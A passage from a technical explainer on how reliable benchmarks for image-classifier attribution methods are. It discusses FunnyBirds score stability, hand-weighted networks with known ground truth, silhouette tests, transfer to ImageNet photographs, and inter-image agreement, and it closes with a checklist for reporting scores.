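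OMENN's results cast doubt on Hesse and colleagues' suggestion that negative values help to tell classes apart. OMENN discards negative values, yet its TS is 0.97 on both VGG16 and the vision transformer, where ordinary Integrated Gradients scores 0.92 and 0.91. The lower TS of the absolute version of Integrated Gradients may instead come from counting evidence against a class as evidence for it. If the beak has a value of 5 and the tail −5, taking absolute values makes them equally important, while discarding the negative value leaves 5 and 0, which preserves their order. On ResNet-50, however, OMENN's TS is only 0.83, against 0.98 for Integrated Gradients, so negative values may still help on some networks.

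## Checking that the scores are stable and valid

BagNet's lead of about 0.02 over ERIG, SIC and OMENN is meaningful only if the scores would be similar on another run. To test this, Hesse and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 a second time with a different random seed and scored Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient on both copies of each network. They also rescored the original copies on 2,500 test images instead of 500.

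The table gives the largest change in each score. The last column is a rough rule derived from these changes, which is explained below.

| Score | New training run, VGG16 and ResNet-50 | New training run, ViT-B/16 | Larger test set, all three | Gap worth reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSDC | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 0.10 |
| PC | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.15 |
| DC | 0.066 | 0.126 | 0.053 | 0.15 |
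| D | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.058 | 0.10 |
| SD | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.05 |
| TS | 0.071 | 0.060 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| Overall | 0.023 | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The overall score is more stable than most of its components, largely because of how it weights them. SD and TS each make up one third of it, D makes up one sixth, and CSDC, PC and DC each make up one eighteenth. A change of 0.126 in DC therefore moves the overall score by only 0.007, so a stable overall score is weak evidence that the completeness scores are stable.

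Hesse and colleagues noticed that the scores changed more when the accuracy of the two copies differed more. The two vision transformers differed by one percentage point, and the other pairs by at most 0.2 points. They suggest using accuracy as an easily computed indicator of stability. That may work, but with only three pairs of networks it's hard to tell whether accuracy or architecture caused the larger change in scores.

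The change in PC on the larger test set is oddly large. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, PC changed by 0.079, while CSDC changed by 0.008 and DC by 0.003. With a PC of 0.94 on 500 images, sampling error would rarely exceed about 0.02. PC also changed by at least 0.027 in the other five comparisons.

One possible reason is that the larger set is harder. ResNet-50 got only one of the 500 original images wrong, so the 0.0124 change in its accuracy must have been a fall. That means it got about 36 of the 2,500 images wrong, a rate that would give about seven errors in the original 500. But harder images should affect the other scores too, so this doesn't fully account for the change. Hesse and colleagues conclude that 500 images are enough, which is fair for the overall score but doubtful for PC.

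### What gap is worth reporting

If retraining the same network can change the overall score by 0.039, a gap that size between two separately trained networks may not be meaningful. The last column of the table rounds the largest change up because six comparisons are a small sample. By this standard, BagNet, SIC and the best results for ERIG and OMENN are tied. Integrated Gradients' scores of 0.85 on VGG16 and 0.81 on ResNet-50 are also too close to distinguish, but Grad-CAM's scores of 0.86 and 0.69 are clearly different.

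Smaller gaps can be meaningful when two methods explain the same trained copy, since differences in training can't favour either method. The choice of test images can still favour one of them. It changed each method's overall score by up to 0.009, so only gaps of about 0.02 or more are worth considering. On the vision transformer, ERIG scored 0.88 and Chefer LRP scored 0.86, which is right at that limit. An evaluator needs to test several trained copies to say that a method is better on vision transformers in general.

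More test images would help, but they take time to process. RISE needs about 50 hours on a fast graphics card for the 2,500 images. A faster option is to compare two methods image by image and calculate the uncertainty of the average difference, which removes much of the variation caused by some birds being harder than others.

None of these checks would catch a systematic mistake, such as the coding error in ProtoPNet's part scores, which would have produced similarly wrong results on every run.

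### Networks with weights set by hand

To check whether a score measures the right thing, it helps to have a network whose reasoning is known exactly. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built one by choosing the weights themselves. They first showed that synthetic data alone wasn't enough by training a network on images where the intended answer depended on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images using only the objects at the edge.

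In the main test, each image contains several patches, each of a different colour, on a plain background. The class is the colour that covers the most pixels. The network detects each colour, counts its pixels and uses the count as the logit for that colour.

It does this with ordinary network operations, mainly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a whole number x, the expression

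ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1 gives a detector that outputs 1 only when x is exactly N. A colour detector combines three of these, one each for the red, green and blue values of a pixel:

colour match = ReLU(red match + green match + blue match − 2)

The result is 1 only if all three values match. One version of the full network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, so it's comparable in size to a small trained network. Every pixel in a patch has the same effect on the count, so the correct map is known for every pixel. Pixels of the target colour are evidence for the class, and pixels of the other patch colours are evidence against it.

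Zhang and colleagues compared each map with the correct one using precision, recall and their combination, F1. They set the pass mark at an F1 of 0.5.

- Integrated Gradients failed when it started from a black image and passed when it started from the true background, a very dark grey with a value of 20 out of 255 in each colour.
- LIME's result depended on how it divided the image into regions. It passed with two of the three division methods they tried, and only one of those two would have passed at 0.6.
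- DeepSHAP, which traces differences from a reference image back through the network, found the right pixels but often got the sign wrong. It passed only when they ignored the sign.
- Grad-CAM passed for pixels that count in favour of the class. Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer for this test to allow for its coarse maps.

The result for Integrated Gradients is relevant to FunnyBirds, where the method also uses a black baseline. Removing a part in FunnyBirds reveals the body or the background rather than a black area, so some of the method's errors there may come from the choice of baseline.

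Zhang and colleagues also used the network to test the evaluation measures. They added channels that react unpredictably to any colour outside the designed set, which imitates a trained network's response to unfamiliar images. Then they ranked the explanation methods by three measures that alter pixels and compared each ranking with the true one.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the truth, no reaction to new colours | With unpredictable reactions |
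|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Insertion and deletion add or remove pixels in order of importance. Sensitivity-N removes sets of pixels and compares the change in output with their total attribution, which makes it the closest of the three to single deletion. Sensitivity-N did best in both conditions, which is encouraging for FunnyBirds. The drop from the first column to the second is also encouraging, because training on incomplete birds is meant to prevent unpredictable reactions. But even without such reactions, insertion agreed only moderately with the truth.

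### Networks built from logical rules

Counting pixels is a simple task, and bird species depend on combinations of parts. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set a network's weights to carry out logical rules. If a and b are 1 when a pattern is present and 0 when it's absent, and the network clips every result to between 0 and 1, then:

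- "a and b" is a + b − 1
- "a or b" is a + b
- "not a" is 1 − a

Each image is a 3-by-3 grid of places for small patterns. One class requires a pattern in a particular place, another in both of two places, another in exactly one of them, and another requires it to be absent from four places. To get the correct map, the researchers traced each pixel's influence back from the output. When either of two patterns would be enough and both are present, they split the credit equally.

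Like FunnyBirds, this benchmark scores what an explanation covers separately from what it wrongly adds. The recall-like score measures how closely the attribution map matches the ground truth on the pixels that matter. The precision-like score falls when the map gives attribution to irrelevant pixels.

| Method | Recall-like score | Precision-like score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.91 | 0.94 |
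| Input×Gradient | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RISE | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.61 | 0.05 |

SmoothGrad and LIME tie on the first score, but most of what LIME adds is wrong. This is good evidence that a benchmark needs something like D, since the correct answer here doesn't depend on a trained network. The ranking is less trustworthy because black is the natural starting image for most of these classes, which suits Integrated Gradients, and because the correct map multiplies the weights by the pixel values, much as Input×Gradient does.

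Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, which they presented at a conference in August 2026, extend the approach to a hand-designed vision transformer. They report four weaknesses of common explanation methods:

- The methods handle pixels that count for a class and pixels that count against it with unequal accuracy.
- They highlight every copy of a pattern, even when only some copies affect the output.
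- They misdescribe non-linear relationships between input and output.
- They don't show that an image belongs to a class because something is missing.

FunnyBirds can't detect the last weakness, because every species has all five parts and no class depends on a part being absent. It would also miss the second weakness for paired parts. The evaluation code scores the two wings as one part, so an explanation that highlighted both would score no lower if the network used only one.

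### Testing CSDC and D with a known rule

CSDC, PC, DC and D can be checked without pixels, because they depend only on a list of parts and the model's response when parts or background objects disappear. A short program that computes 50 logits from the names of the parts in a picture could therefore replace the network. Setting a network's weights to recognise FunnyBirds from pixels would be hard, because the birds appear from many viewpoints and in different lighting. With 500 birds and 32 combinations of parts, the program would need 16,000 quick calculations, plus a few more for the background objects, and no rendering.

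The evaluator would then submit the true list, which the program's rule makes known. Any marks it loses are the benchmark's error.

One useful rule is the earlier one that recognises a bird from either its tail or its wings, because each is unique to its species. Suppose the picture also has four background objects that the rule doesn't use. The correct explanation lists the tail and the wings. It gets full marks on CSDC and PC, and on DC if the bird without them no longer has the highest logit for its species. But D counts both as irrelevant, along with the other three parts and the four objects, so D is 1 − 2/9, or 0.78, and completeness is 0.89. The correct explanation therefore loses 0.11 in completeness, and would lose 0.20 if D counted only bird parts.

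Other rules would reveal other errors. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) collects small hand-built models that each test one kind of behaviour, much as unit tests check individual functions in software. In one model, some inputs add the same amount to every class's logit. This leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an explanation of the prediction should give these inputs no importance.

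A bird version might add 2 to all 50 logits whenever the feet are visible. Removing the feet would lower a target logit of 12 by 17%, so they would count as relevant under D. An explanation that listed the feet would therefore not be penalized on D, although the probabilities would be identical without them. Whether this is an error depends on whether the explanation is about the logit or the prediction, and anyone publishing a score should say which.

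CSDC should be tested on a rule that uses one sufficient set of parts and ignores another. The report card for such a rule would show how often, across the 50 real species, an explanation gets a full score for naming parts the model never used. So far, this weakness of CSDC is only theoretical.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their hand-set network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, so passing a test on such a network doesn't prove that a method or score works on trained networks, though failing is more informative.

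### The birds in silhouette

A score can also be checked by changing how it compares an explanation with the measured answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues did this in their September 2026 study with the silhouettes of the birds, which left 47 species. They trained the last layers of a ResNet-50 to recognise them, with an F1 of 0.89. Then they removed each part, recorded the change in output and gave that number to every pixel of the part, which produced a correct map for each bird.

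They compared six methods with these maps using three measures:

- Similarity (SIM) takes the smaller of the two values at each pixel and adds these up. If both maps have a total of 1, a perfect match scores 1.
- Area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a relevant pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen one. Guessing gives 0.5.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) grows when a map gives almost nothing to pixels that matter, so lower is better.

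| Method | SIM | AUC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |

LIME is last on SIM and first on the other two. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. Both then give the background little or no importance, so they do well on AUC. But they don't divide the importance correctly among the parts of the bird, which lowers SIM.

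Suppose a bird covers 20 of an image's 100 pixels. Its beak has 4 pixels and 80% of the importance, and its wings have 16 pixels and the other 20%. Map A spreads its attribution evenly over the bird. Map B puts all of it on three pixels of the beak.

| Map | SIM | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A, the whole bird | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B, three beak pixels | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Map B is closer to the true distribution, but it gives most of the bird's pixels a value of zero, the same as the background. Map A is only the bird's outline and contains no information about the network, yet it scores 0.90 on AUC. LIME's 0.932 is therefore poor evidence that it found the parts that mattered.

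Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low AUC of the gradient methods to maps that favour the centre of the image. The example suggests that maps that are zero over most of the bird could also be a reason. A plain silhouette makes such maps likely because it has detail only at its edges.

The SIM results need some caution. Integrated Gradients has a mean of 0.380 and a standard deviation of 0.430 over the images. On a scale from 0 to 1, a spread that large is possible only if many images score close to 0 and many others close to 1. Near-perfect matches are surprising for a method whose maps are usually speckled, so some of those images are worth looking at. The SIM standard deviation listed for KernelSHAP is 1.210, which is impossible on this scale. The same number appears in its KL column, so it's probably a copying error.

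Silhouettes may also distort the correct answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe removing a part by setting its pixels to the background value. The eyes usually lie inside the outline of the head, where a silhouette doesn't show them. Removing them this way cuts a hole in the head that reveals their position and shape. The network's response to the hole then counts as the importance of eyes that the silhouette didn't show. Re-rendering the bird without eyes would leave the silhouette unchanged.

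The study also covers time series and tables of numbers. RISE did best on the time series, which were made from the birds' outlines. The plain gradient did best on the tables, as expected, since the correct answer there is the effect of a very small change.

The disagreement between the measures isn't unusual. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, notes that researchers have measured faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is to check whether the attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. Some methods guarantee this by design, so they pass whether or not they divide the total sensibly among the features.

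### From birds to photographs

Computer-drawn birds are useful for choosing a method only if the results have some bearing on photographs. In 2024, Hesse and colleagues made a comparison possible by running a version of single deletion on ImageNet, using the networks they had trained on images with missing patches. They deleted each of the 16 patches in turn and measured the drop in the target logit. The score is the average rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch.

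The test ranked the methods almost identically across five training runs of ResNet-50, with rank correlations of at least 0.996. Filling the missing patches with random or blurred pixels instead of a constant colour also changed the ranking little, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. Dividing each photograph into 4 or 64 patches instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the original ranking. With 64 patches, however, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to compare them well.

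They also published single deletion scores on the birds for the same 19 methods. The table shows some of them, with the bird scores converted to average correlations so both columns use the same scale. Both columns are for ResNet-50.

| Method | Photographs | Birds | Rank on photographs | Rank on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, starting from random noise | 0.26 | 0.12 | 1 | 3 |
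| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.11 | 2 (tied) | 5 (tied) |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from black | 0.20 | 0.17 | 5 | 1 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.15 | 7 | 2 |
| Gradient, absolute | 0.13 | 0.03 | 8 | 15 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.07 | 0.09 | 15 | 10 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.05 | −0.04 | 18 | 19 |

The two rankings of the 19 methods have a correlation of about 0.67. The best six methods on photographs are all among the best eight on birds, and the same two methods are worst on both. The ranking on birds is therefore good enough to rule out weak methods, but not to pick the best one. For example, RISE is second on birds but only average on photographs.

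Noise in the bird scores probably explains part of the difference. Before conversion, all 19 scores lie between 0.479 and 0.587, and a new training run or larger test set can change SD on ResNet-50 by 0.02 or 0.03. Grad-CAM and its four variants score within 0.005 of each other, so their ranking is not meaningful.

Other differences are probably real. Integrated Gradients works better with a black starting image on the birds, but with random noise on photographs. This agrees with AttributionLab's finding that the method is sensitive to the starting image. Settings tuned on synthetic images may therefore not be the best ones for photographs.

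Conclusions about networks only partly carry over between the two tests. Most methods score higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 in both. ViT-B/16 is the hardest of the three networks to explain on photographs, but on the birds, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE all rank parts better on it than on ResNet-50.

BagNet does well on both photographs and birds, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.52. The correlation may be higher on photographs because fewer of the 33-pixel squares that BagNet scores extend beyond the region that the evaluator removes. A patch of a standard ImageNet photograph is 56 pixels wide, while many bird parts are smaller.

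On photographs, more accurate ImageNet networks tended to have less accurate attribution maps, and the scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers. This trade-off is not visible with the birds, because nearly all networks recognise them almost perfectly.

Only single deletion has been compared in this way. The comparison could be extended to D, because the same experiment shows which patches can be removed without lowering the logit by 5%. It couldn't be extended to CSDC, because nobody knows the sufficient sets for a photograph.

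### Whether the ranking holds for a single image

An average over hundreds of images can be very stable and still be a poor guide to the next one. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed a test for this from psychology, where researchers check whether different raters agree. They treated each image as a rater that ranks the explanation methods, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's α:

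α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An α of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

Tomsett and colleagues tested four explanation methods and an edge detector on a network that classifies small photographs. They altered pixels in order of importance and measured how much the network's confidence fell. The highest α was 0.48. It fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, which was easy to rank, and to 0.13 when they replaced the pixels with random colours instead of the average colour.

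The choice of replacement colour also changed which method came first. In a test that altered the least important pixels first, where a good map should cause little change, the edge detector was among the best methods, although it uses no information about the network. It did well because it gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little information.

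Later results are better. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested scores based on mosaics of photographs. For the share of positive attribution that falls on the right tiles, α was 0.71 on ResNet50 with all ImageNet classes and 0.88 when the mosaics contained only cats and sports cars. It stayed below 0.6 on VGG11, a smaller network. The reliability of a score therefore depends on the network and images as well as the formula.

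Reliable scores can still rank the methods differently, and Fresz and colleagues found that theirs usually did. They also point out that a map with a single highlighted pixel could get a perfect score. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising α by changing how the network is trained, which is similar in spirit to training on incomplete birds.

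Anyone running FunnyBirds could calculate α from the scores for individual images. It would probably be low for single deletion, because with only five parts the correlation for a random order has a standard deviation of 0.5, so one image gives very little information about a method.

A low α wouldn't invalidate the averages. If one method beats another on 300 of 500 pictures, its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the other method is still better on the other 200. Researchers comparing methods need the average, but a doctor or engineer who has to rely on one explanation also needs to know how often the better method loses.

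### What to report with a score

- All six scores separately, with a blank where a score doesn't exist
- The conversion into parts, the threshold t and how the evaluator chose it, and whether D includes background objects
- The network's accuracy, its background independence and the average number of irrelevant parts per picture
- The range over at least three training runs, or a clear statement that the result is for one trained copy
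- The uncertainty over test images, and the share of images on which each method wins
- Results for an empty list, a list of all five parts and a random list
- Single deletion on photographs, if the method is meant for them
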